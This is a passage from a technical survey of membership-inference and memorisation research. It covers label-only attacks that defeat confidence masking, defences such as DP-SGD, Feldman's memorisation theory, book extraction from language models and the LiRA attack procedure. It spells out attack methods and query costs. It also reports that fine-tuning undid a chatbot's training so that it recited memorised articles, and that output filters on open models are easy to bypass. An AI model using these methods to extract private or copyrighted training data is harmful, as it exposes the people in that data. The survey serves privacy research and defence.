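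On every non-image dataset, the label-only attack came within 4 points of the confidence attack, and it beat that attack on Purchase100. On CIFAR-100, the attack using boundary distance alone scored 88.0%, and the one using rotated or shifted copies scored 84.6%. Adult, where the confidence scores revealed almost nothing extra, was the only dataset on which the label-only queries gained nothing over the misclassification attack.

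The 50.0% figures come from an attacker who did not adapt to MemGuard. Song and Mittal's adapted attacks had reached 69.1% on Location and 74.2% on Texas100. Label-only attacks reached about 89% and 80% on the same datasets, although the target models were not identical. By this measure, MemGuard lowers the accuracy of the best attack by less than 4 points on Location and Texas100 and not at all on Purchase100. It still makes the attacker send more queries.

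Li and Zhang got the same result on images. On a CIFAR-10 network, MemGuard cut the AUC of a score-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52, while the boundary attack stayed at 0.87. On the face photographs, the score-based attack's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.51, while the boundary attack stayed at 0.86.

### Confidence masking

Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the term "confidence masking" for any defence that tries to prevent membership inference by directly reducing what the confidence scores reveal, while hardly affecting the predicted labels. They put MemGuard, rounding the scores, and returning only the highest few scores in this category. MemGuard doesn't change the labels at all, even for the altered copies of an input that the attacker makes. The researchers conclude that no defence can stop membership inference by processing the confidence vector alone.

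"Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" also counts adversarial regularisation as a confidence-masking defence, which is more debatable because it retrains the model. In tests on networks trained with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the defence brought the confidence attack to within 3 points of chance. Label-only attacks did much better, because the defence had only slightly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. But it kept them within 3 points of the misclassification attack, so it removed some of the leak as well as hiding some. Stronger settings protected more but lowered test accuracy, which ranged from 45% down to 20%.

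Later defences have repeated the mistake. One, HAMP, trains the model to be less certain and also replaces the scores it returns, keeping only the predicted label. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reproduced a label-only attack on HAMP, using mislabelled records planted in the training set. The attack identified 28.5% of the planted records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members.

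### Attackers who don't know the correct label

The misclassification attack needs the record's correct label, which the attacker may not know. Some label-only attacks work without it. In Li and Zhang's boundary attack, for example, the attacker only needs to see when the model's predicted label changes from its original prediction.

Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, estimated the confidence vector from predicted labels. Their attack queries the model with 100 noisy copies of a record and counts the labels. If the model labels 90 copies pneumonia, 7 bronchitis and 3 asthma, the estimated vector is 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The attacker guesses "member" if the largest entry passes a threshold. On Location, the attack had an AUC of 0.89, the same as an attack that used the real scores. It had 0.63 against 0.64 on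 Texas100, and 0.67 against 0.69 on Purchase100. Small amounts of noise worked best. On Texas100, the best setting flipped each feature with a probability of 0.005, or about 31 of the 6,170 features.

The attack was less effective on images. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.66 with labels and 0.78 with scores. It was also less accurate than the misclassification attack on CIFAR-100 and Texas100, so an attacker who knows the correct label should use the misclassification attack instead. Rahimian and colleagues did not test the attack against MemGuard, but it uses only predicted labels, which MemGuard does not change.

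### Which defences helped

If hiding the scores doesn't work, the owner has to change the model. Data augmentation is one candidate because it reduces overfitting. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on shifted copies of 2,500 images. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% without shifts to 58.7% with shifts of up to five pixels, and both the confidence attack and the boundary attack became less accurate. But the augmentation attack, which queries shifted copies, became more accurate because the network had memorised those copies too. It was more accurate than the confidence attack had been on the network trained without augmentation. They trained on every possible shift in each pass over the data, which maximises this leak. With a standard training recipe that reached 96% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the augmentation attack was at least as accurate as the confidence attack.

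They then tried dropout, L1 and L2 regularisation (L1 penalises the absolute size of the parameters), transfer learning and DP-SGD, again on 2,500 images. Most of these did not keep even the misclassification attack below 60%. Only strong L2 regularisation and DP-SGD consistently reduced the leak, and both greatly reduced test accuracy. When DP-SGD was weak enough to match the accuracy of an undefended model, its epsilon was above 100, which gives almost no formal guarantee.

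Transfer learning gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on the CIFAR-10 images. None of their attacks then did better than the misclassification attack. Combining transfer learning with DP-SGD reduced the leak further with little loss of accuracy. Transfer learning requires a related dataset that isn't itself sensitive. For owners who can't find one, dropout gave the best balance.

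Choquette-Choo and colleagues also repeated the test on unusual images only. The attacker runs the candidates through a shadow model and compares the values in its last hidden layer. An image with fewer than ten close neighbours counts as an outlier, and the attacker sets the distance threshold for "close" so that 2% of candidates are outliers. Guessing only about these images always made the attack more precise. Strong L2 regularisation and DP-SGD were the only defences that still protected the outliers.

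All these networks had small training sets and large generalisation gaps, and every attack weakened as the training set grew. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which defences fail, but it can't show how much a large, well-trained model leaks through its labels.

### Limiting and detecting queries

Label-only attacks need many queries, so an owner might limit how many each customer can send. The boundary attack stops improving at about 2,500 queries per record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote prices of about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, so testing one record would cost about $0.25. Testing 10,000 patients would take about 25 million queries and cost about $2,500.

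They doubt that query limits would help, because an attacker can open many accounts and the attacks also work with few queries. With fewer than 100 queries per record, their attack beat the misclassification attack by 4 points. With 131 queries, Li and Zhang's boundary attack had an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100.

Later attacks need fewer queries. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) describes moving the record towards a fixed reference point and noting where the label changes, which takes fewer queries than searching for the nearest part of the decision boundary. According to *XposedMIA* (2026), one later attack learns typical distances to the boundary from shadow models and needs about 10 to 50 queries per record, and another, OSLO, needs a single label.

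An owner could also look for clusters of similar queries, such as hundreds of near-copies of one photograph. Rahimian and colleagues mention that a service can detect and block repeated queries, but they did not build or test a detector. Such a detector would probably catch a careless boundary attack, but it would have trouble with an attacker who sends three rotated copies from different accounts. It would miss the transfer attack, whose queries are all about different records. It could also flag honest customers who send near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video.

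### Randomising the labels

The remaining option is to sometimes return a wrong label, which gives up the guarantee that made MemGuard attractive. Rahimian and colleagues adapted randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The service tosses a coin and returns the model's prediction on tails. On heads it tosses again, returning the model's prediction on heads and a random other label on tails. The model's prediction therefore comes back 75% of the time. With $C$ classes, a single answer satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of $\ln(3(C-1))$, which is 3.3 for ten classes and 5.7 for a hundred. This limits what one answer reveals about the model's prediction, but the protection weakens with every further query.

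If the model's accuracy is $a$, the expected accuracy of the randomised labels is

$$0.75\,a + \frac{0.25}{C-1}(1-a)$$

The table applies this formula to the accuracies (in percent) that Rahimian and colleagues report, and gives the AUC of their label-only attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, randomised labels | Attack AUC, true labels | Attack AUC, randomised labels | Attack AUC, DP-SGD |
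|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 52.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35 | 26.4 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Purchase100 | 78 | 58.6 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Texas100 | 56 | 42.1 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Location | 61 | 46.1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Randomising the predicted labels loses a quarter of the model's correct answers and still leaks much of the membership information. DP-SGD protected better on every dataset, with a noise level chosen to keep at least 80% of the original accuracy. An attacker can also average out the randomness by querying many noisy copies of a record. If a member keeps its label in 90% of noisy copies and a non-member in 60%, randomising lowers those shares to about 68% and 45%, which the attacker can still tell apart with enough copies.

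*LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) randomises the input instead. It makes many noisy copies of each query, averages the model's outputs and returns the label with the highest average. The label then stays the same throughout a region around each record, so the attacker can't measure the record's original distance to the decision boundary. On images, attackers who didn't know the correct labels did no better than chance, and those who knew them did about as well as the misclassification attack. The model's test accuracy fell as the noise grew.

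The defence badly damaged the model on data with yes-or-no features. With the stronger of two settings on Location, the attack's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80.25%, but the model's accuracy on non-members fell from 55% to 15.5%, while its accuracy on members was still 98.5%. This widened the gap from 45 to 83 points. By the formula, the misclassification attack's accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 91.5%, so the defence would help an attacker who knows the correct labels. On Purchase, the model's accuracy on non-members fell from 65.5% to 13.5%.

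### What this means for deliberately hidden data

Neither Choquette-Choo and colleagues nor Li and Zhang tested data deliberately hidden in a model, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from how the methods work. Capacity abuse, which stores secrets in a model's labels for synthetic inputs, would survive MemGuard just as label-only attacks do, and the attacker would decode the same bits. The other three encodings from 2017 store data in the parameters, so anyone with the model file could still read it.

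Randomised labels would hinder the attack, but the attacker could work around them. With two classes, a quarter of the answers would be wrong, and the attacker would recover a pixel stored in four bits correctly only 32% of the time. If the service makes a new random choice for every query, the attacker can send each synthetic input 25 times and take the majority answer, which is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, the malicious code can store each bit under several different inputs, though it can then hide less data.

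Query limits should work better against extracting hidden data than against membership inference. Each face hidden in the 2017 gender classifier takes 10,000 queries to read, or 250,000 if the attacker has to repeat them.

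## Why accurate models memorise unusual records: evidence from 2019 to 2026

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that for many kinds of data, a model has to memorise some records to reach the lowest possible error on new ones. For such data, this contradicts the assumption behind the early defences that models leak because they overfit, so better training would improve both privacy and accuracy. Feldman started from the observation that image and text classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, even when they label only 50–80% of new records correctly. Large datasets always include some mislabelled and bizarre records, so a model that fits nearly everything must have memorised those too. If memorising only did harm, developers who tune their models for accuracy on new data would have got rid of it.

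### The memorisation score

Feldman defines a record's memorisation score as the chance that the model predicts its label correctly when the record is in the training set, minus the chance when it isn't:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

$A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without record $i$, and $h$ the trained model. Training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values, so each chance is the fraction of many training runs in which the outcome occurs.

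Suppose a hospital trains 100 models with the record of an asthma patient who has unusual symptoms, and 100 without it. If 95 of the models trained on the record diagnose asthma but only 10 of the others do, the record's memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. For a typical pneumonia patient, the figures might be 99 and 97, a score of 0.02. Models trained on these records fit both about equally well, but they could have worked out the pneumonia case from other patients.

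The score, averaged over the records in a training set and over many possible training sets, equals the generalisation gap. The earlier model, with 99% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy, therefore has an average score of about 0.14. It may have memorised 14% of its labels outright, or training on each record may have made it slightly more likely to predict that record's label correctly.

The score concerns labels only, so a high score, like the random-label experiment, doesn't prove that the model stored the whole record.

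### Kinds of record that appear once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data, a pattern known as a long tail. Many rare subpopulations have exactly one record in a training set, which Feldman calls a singleton.

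Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records, and the model can recognise a condition only if it has trained on an example. A tenth of the hospital's patients have one of 1,000 uncommon conditions, each of which affects one patient in 10,000. Another tenth have one of ten million extremely rare conditions, each of which affects one patient in 100 million. About 368 of the uncommon conditions and 1,000 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set. Memorising the 368 uncommon cases lets the model diagnose another 3.7% of future patients. Memorising the 1,000 extremely rare cases helps with about one future patient in 100,000.

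The training algorithm can't tell the useful conditions from the 1,000 that are almost useless, because each has appeared once. To gain the 3.7%, it has to memorise all 1,368.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing:

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot E[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ mislabels}]$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected error on new records, and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error any algorithm could reach with the same number of training records, $n$. The price per singleton, $\tau_1$, is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

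$$\tau_1 = \frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In the hospital example, the 1,368 singletons are together worth 3.7% of accuracy, so $\tau_1$ is about 0.0000269, or 0.27/$n$. Feldman also works out the Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/$i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, about 17% of the records are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/$n$. If there are ten equally common labels, an algorithm that doesn't fit the singletons makes about 7 points more errors than the best possible algorithm, whose own error is about 15%.

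The same reasoning justifies memorising some wrong labels. If a singleton's recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to predict that label, even though this sometimes means memorising a mistake. Memorising a wrong label on an ordinary pneumonia patient doesn't help, because plenty of similar records have the right label.

The accuracy lost by ignoring singletons depends on subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/$n$. If the hospital had only the freak conditions, the training set would still contain 1,000 singletons, but ignoring them all would lower accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point.

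The proof needs several other assumptions:

- A random process draws the frequencies independently from a list and then rescales them to add up to 1. The labels don't depend on the frequencies.
- The algorithm may know the list, but not which subpopulation has which frequency.
- The error is an average over many problems drawn in this way.
- For real data, where the same record hardly ever recurs exactly, a model that is right about one member of a subpopulation must tend to be right about the others. Feldman showed that this holds for some linear classifiers and expects it to hold for neural networks.
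- Fitting a singleton requires memorising it only if the rest of the data doesn't give away its label.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### What happens when the memorised images go

Measuring every score directly would take millions of training runs, because each record needs its own set of models trained without it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated the scores for all CIFAR-100 images from the same 4,000 networks. They trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so each image was in the training sets of about 2,800 networks and missing from those of the other 1,200. They did the same for MNIST, and for ImageNet with 2,000 networks.

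About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Some were unusual examples of their class, and others were ambiguous or mislabelled. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of them and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average images, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only about 0.8 points, and a network trained without nearly a third of the data still did almost as well.

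A more specific prediction is that each memorised image helps the model label new images of the same rare kind. To test this, Feldman and Zhang calculated each training image's influence on each test image, which is the model's chance of labelling the test image correctly when trained with the training image minus its chance when trained without it. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

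CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs of training and test images, covering 888 of its 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had that much influence. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss.

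This is good evidence for Feldman's argument, though the CIFAR-100 results overstate it slightly. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which got into both the training and test sets because of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those were similar-looking pictures from different sources. On MNIST, where handwritten digits vary little, the researchers found only 35 pairs.

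*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Tasks that require whole records

Brown and colleagues asked when an accurate model must store a whole record, including details irrelevant to the task, rather than just its label.

In one of their tasks, each record has $d$ yes-or-no features and belongs to one of many groups, and the model must predict the group. Each group fixes a small, secret set of features at particular values. Every other feature is independently yes or no with equal probability. Their experiments used 500 training records, 500 equally common groups and 1,000 features, of which each group fixed about 170.

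When a group has only one training record, that record doesn't reveal which 170 of its 1,000 features matter. A new member of the group will match the record on those 170 and on about half of the other 830, or about 585 in all, while an outsider will match it on about 500. These counts vary by about 16 by chance, so a model that stores the whole record can easily tell the two apart. If the model stored only 100 of the features, a member would match on about 58 and an outsider on about 50, with a chance variation of about 5, and some of the several hundred other groups would match just as well by luck. An accurate model therefore has to store many features that are only noise.

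Brown and colleagues proved that no cleverer summary avoids this. They measure memorisation by

$$I(X; M \mid P)$$

which is how much the model $M$ reveals about the training set $X$ to someone who already knows the exact distribution $P$ that the data came from. General knowledge about the groups therefore doesn't count. For any algorithm whose error is close to the best possible, this quantity is at least a constant fraction of $nd$, the total number of bits in the training set.

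Their other task resembles language modelling. Each group has a reference string, each record is a noisy copy of the string's beginning, and the model must predict the next symbol. As its error approaches the optimum, the model must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of the records. For the group-naming task, their method cannot prove that the model must encode more than about 72% of the information in the singletons, but they conjecture that the true figure is also close to 100%.

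These theorems assume that there are roughly as many groups as records, so about 37% of the groups appear exactly once. They also assume that the groups are independent of one another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for images or language, but expect weaker versions of the theorems to hold without it. The requirement to memorise disappears with enough data, because once the number of records reaches a few times $N \log N$, where $N$ is the number of groups, probably no group appears only once.

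The theorems concern what a model contains, which an attacker may be unable to extract. But in the experiments, the query attack on logistic regression described earlier recovered every bit of the singletons it targeted, and a similar attack recovered about 98% of the bits from a small neural network. After about 750 training steps, the network still mislabelled almost every new record from the singleton groups, yet an attacker could recover nearly 90% of the singletons' bits. An owner who stopped training then would have exposed those records while gaining little accuracy on their groups.

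### More examples, less memorisation

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how the memorisation requirement shrinks when a group has more than one example. Their model trains on $n$ members of a group, then must decide whether a new record belongs to it.

To do better than guessing, the model needs on the order of one bit of information about new members. All of it has to come from the training records, which are only weakly related to any new member. By a result from information theory called a strong data processing inequality, the model has at most a fraction $\rho$ as much information about a new member as about its training records. It must therefore hold at least about $1/\rho$ bits about those records. When each group is a bell-shaped cloud of points around an unknown centre, $\rho$ is about $n/d$,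 so the model must hold at least about $d/n$ bits. Feldman and colleagues subtract the model's information about the centre, because that is legitimate knowledge of the group. This hardly changes the answer while $n$ is well below $\sqrt{d}$.

With 10,000 features, a model must memorise on the order of 10,000 bits about a group with one example and 1,000 bits about a group with ten. A simple method comes close to this minimum by averaging the group's $n$ examples and keeping about $d/n$ of the $d$ features. Fewer features are enough for larger groups because an average is less noisy than a single record.

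The requirement falls differently for other kinds of group. In a yes-or-no version of the cloud, it falls in the same way until $n$ reaches about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 examples here, and soon afterwards drops almost to zero, because the model can then find the centre by majority vote and doesn't need individual records. In the 2021 group-naming task, each extra example cuts the requirement to a quarter, because features that differ between members can't be the fixed ones.

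These results assume that members of a group resemble each other just enough for one example to suffice, and that the groups' centres are random. The yes-or-no result also limits the number of possible models, though very loosely. Feldman and colleagues extended the method to mixtures of many groups, where the groups with the fewest examples add the most to what the model must memorise.

### Books inside language models

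A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and the label it predicts is the next token, a word or part of a word. If it memorises the label at every position in a passage, it can reproduce the passage.

To test for this, researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of that exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

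$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

If the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, $p_z$ would be only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average of roughly 87% per token. A model almost never gives such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless it has memorised them. The researchers moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which produced about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*.

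Researchers tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have trained on. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely, which an average over many texts would have hidden. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

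Commercial chatbots also give mixed results. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.6% of *1984* and Grok 3 reproduced 9.6%. Asked for *Beloved*, Grok 3 wrote 26,454 words, none of which counted as a match. Models that reproduce little of a particular book may still store a lot of text. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) considers it well established that some open and commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text, measured in words rather than as a share of the training data.

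Cooper wrote that note to dispute a more dramatic result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three leading models on an author's books and reported that they could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some books left out of the fine-tuning. The measure counted any run of five matching words, whereas the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers sampled 100 answers for every excerpt, so they searched generated text about 100 times as long as each book. The prompts were detailed summaries, which may have revealed some of the wording, and no control experiment measured how often such matches occur by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, hundreds of consecutive words from some books, were real extraction. The criticism of the 85–90% figure is convincing, since stock phrases alone would cover part of any novel.

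### How much a parameter can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object to defining memorisation as extraction, because a model can produce a string by working it out, as when it correctly answers a sum it never trained on. They instead measure how much of a record a model has memorised by how many fewer bits it takes to encode the record with that model than with a reference model that has learned only the general patterns in the data.

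Researchers measured capacity by training small language models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If someone can use a trained model to encode one of its training sequences in 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604. Total memorisation rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with twice as many parameters could memorise about twice as much. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The 2017 attack that overwrote low-order bits stored 18 bits per parameter, but it wrote them directly into the file, whereas these models learned their data by gradient descent.

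Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates for language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained for a new task while the original model stays unchanged. An adapter for one model stored 2.00 bits per parameter. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters could hold about 2.5 megabytes of a client's data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels. The figures depend on the type of model, the data and the length of training, and most are lower bounds, since longer training might have stored more.

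Morris and colleagues use the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of training data, so it can't have memorised more than a small fraction of that data. That fraction could still include a particular book. By the same estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters has room for more than 100,000 uncompressed novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*. These estimates extrapolate a long way, because the largest model in the random-token experiments had about 20 million parameters.

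On real text, the models memorised individual sequences until they reached capacity. As the training set grew further, they relied more on general patterns and memorised less about each sequence. Memorisation per record therefore increases with model size and decreases with training set size.

Repetition should increase memorisation too. Every copy of a passage contributes a gradient, so a passage that appears 100 times pushes the parameters about 100 times as hard in each pass over the data as one that appears once. Feldman's theorem also implies that fitting the repeated passage matters more for accuracy, because an item's expected frequency rises with the number of times it has appeared. Famous novels are widely copied and quoted online, which may be why Llama 3.1 70B has memorised so much of *Harry Potter*, but Cooper and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why models memorise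 some texts and not others.

### Defences that change only the outputs

If memorised labels help make a model accurate, a defence that never changes labels, such as MemGuard, preserves them by design. The misclassification attack exploits these labels directly, since its advantage over guessing equals the average memorisation score.

Feldman's theorem still applies if the defence also changes labels, because a model with a filter on its outputs is still a way of turning training records into predictions. If the filter mislabels singletons, the system loses about $\tau_1$ of accuracy for each one. The owner could avoid most of this loss by mislabelling only the exact training records, which, as Feldman points out, would hardly affect accuracy on new ones. But this would probably make the leak worse, because an attacker who changed a record slightly would see the label switch back to the correct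 one.

The memorisation happens mainly in the layers before the last one, so an owner could not remove it just by replacing the last layer. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept every layer except the last, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random subsets of the images. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had trained on every image and had already placed the memorised ones close to others of their class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made almost no difference to whether the network classified it correctly.

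For language models, the equivalent of confidence masking is training a chatbot not to recite text, or filtering its answers. Both leave the memorised text in the parameters. Chatbots rarely produce training data in standard tests, but Cooper reports that colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to undo some of ChatGPT's chatbot training, and it then produced parts of *New York Times* articles it had already memorised. Anyone who has an open model's parameters can bypass a filter completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues add that US copyright law might treat a model as a copy of a book it has memorised, even if nobody can practically extract the text.

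### How much an owner could remove cheaply

The case against Feldman is that much memorisation serves no purpose and is easy to remove, for example by deleting repeated copies from the training data (deduplication). Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, then tested whether they could complete 64-token sequences from the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence, but those trained on large datasets completed training sequences almost exactly as often as sequences they had never seen. General knowledge of language therefore explained all the successful extractions from the models trained on large datasets, and simple membership inference also performed close to random guessing.

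This result applies to the average sequence in a huge dataset. A hospital's fine-tuning set of a few thousand letters is much closer in size to the small training sets, which the models reproduced in full. Deduplication also doesn't protect a record that appears only once, which is the case Feldman's theorem covers.

Feldman's assumptions suggest other ways to reduce memorisation. The most direct is to collect more examples of rare groups. For the bell-shaped clouds, Feldman and colleagues proved that this is the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy. Outside knowledge could also help. An algorithm given the true frequencies could ignore the freak cases, and one that could already predict a record's label would not need to memorise it. This fits Choquette-Choo and colleagues' earlier finding that networks first trained on a related public dataset leaked less.

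Feldman argues that the regularised networks tested by Arpit and colleagues in 2017 were still memorising heavily, because nearly all of them fitted the real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy. The 2017 results had made regularisation look like a way to reduce memorisation with little loss of accuracy.

Stronger limits reduce memorisation, but some groups lose more accuracy than others. A model can usually learn the labels of common groups from their many examples without memorising individual records, but its accuracy on a rare group may depend on a single record, as it did for most of the affected test images in CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang therefore expect any technique that restricts memorisation, including compressing a model to save space, to harm under-represented groups disproportionately.

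## Counting confident identifications: the likelihood-ratio attack and its successors, 2021 to 2026

If a model memorises mainly its unusual records, an attack can succeed against a few people and fail against everybody else. Attack accuracy hides this because it averages over all the guesses. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. A selective attack is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest, while a uniform attack has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 10,000 patients, and the attacker has their records and those of 10,000 other people. The selective attack is right about 20 people and, on average, half of the other 19,980. That makes 10,010 correct guesses, the same average as the uniform attack. But the selective attack reveals with certainty whether 20 particular people were in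 the training data, while the uniform attack reveals almost nothing about anyone.

The loss-threshold attack, which guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record is low, is similarly unable to identify members with confidence. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members, so the attack can still rule out membership. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, a measure on which this attack scored zero.

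### Comparing models with and without the record

A single loss threshold fails because some records are easy. A typical pneumonia case gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while an unusual asthma case may get a fairly high loss even after training. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, judges each record against its own history:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half don't. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for most datasets. Each training set was a random half of all the candidate records, so the same models served for every candidate.
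2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the record and notes the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct label. The attacker rescales this to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that didn't. This takes four numbers, the means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and the variances $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
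4. The attacker queries the target model with the record and rescales its probability in the same way, which gives $\phi_{\text{obs}}$.
5. The attacker guesses "member" if the following ratio passes a threshold:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\mathcal N(\phi \mid \mu, \sigma^2)$ is the height of the bell curve at $\phi$. Step 2 rescales the probabilities because raw ones pile up near 0 and 1 and don't form a bell curve. The attacker fits curves because the target false-positive rate is 0.1%, but only 128 of the models never trained on the record. Counting how many of those models exceed a threshold can't measure a rate below 1 in 128, but a fitted curve can be used to estimate one.

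The table gives an invented example in which every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. The probability corresponding to each value of $\phi$ is in brackets.

| | Unusual asthma patient | Typical pneumonia patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $\phi$, models trained without the record | −2.0 (0.12) | 4.0 (0.982) |
| Mean $\phi$, models trained with the record | 1.0 (0.73) | 4.5 (0.989) |
| $\phi$ from the target model | 0.85 (0.70) | 4.60 (0.990) |
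| Likelihood ratio | 57 | 1.2 |

A loss threshold would flag the pneumonia patient's record as training data first, because 0.99 is higher than 0.70, but LiRA flags the asthma patient's record, because models rarely give it a probability of 0.70 unless they trained on it.

The distance between the two curves determines how exposed a record is. If both curves have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker has unlimited shadow models, the true-positive rate for one record, as *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) derives it, is

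$$\text{TPR} = 1 - F\!\left(F^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA would detect the asthma patient in 46% of the models that trained on that record, and the pneumonia patient in 0.5%.

This version has a practical drawback. When a new candidate arrives, the attacker has to train new models that include it. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed an offline version, which uses only models trained without the record and prepares them in advance. It measures how surprising the target's confidence would be for a non-member:

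$$\Lambda = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi_{\text{obs}}], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})$$

A model that had never trained on the asthma record would give it confidence this high only 0.2% of the time, so its score is 0.998. For the pneumonia patient's record, the chance is 28%, so the score is 0.72.

### LiRA against the earlier attacks

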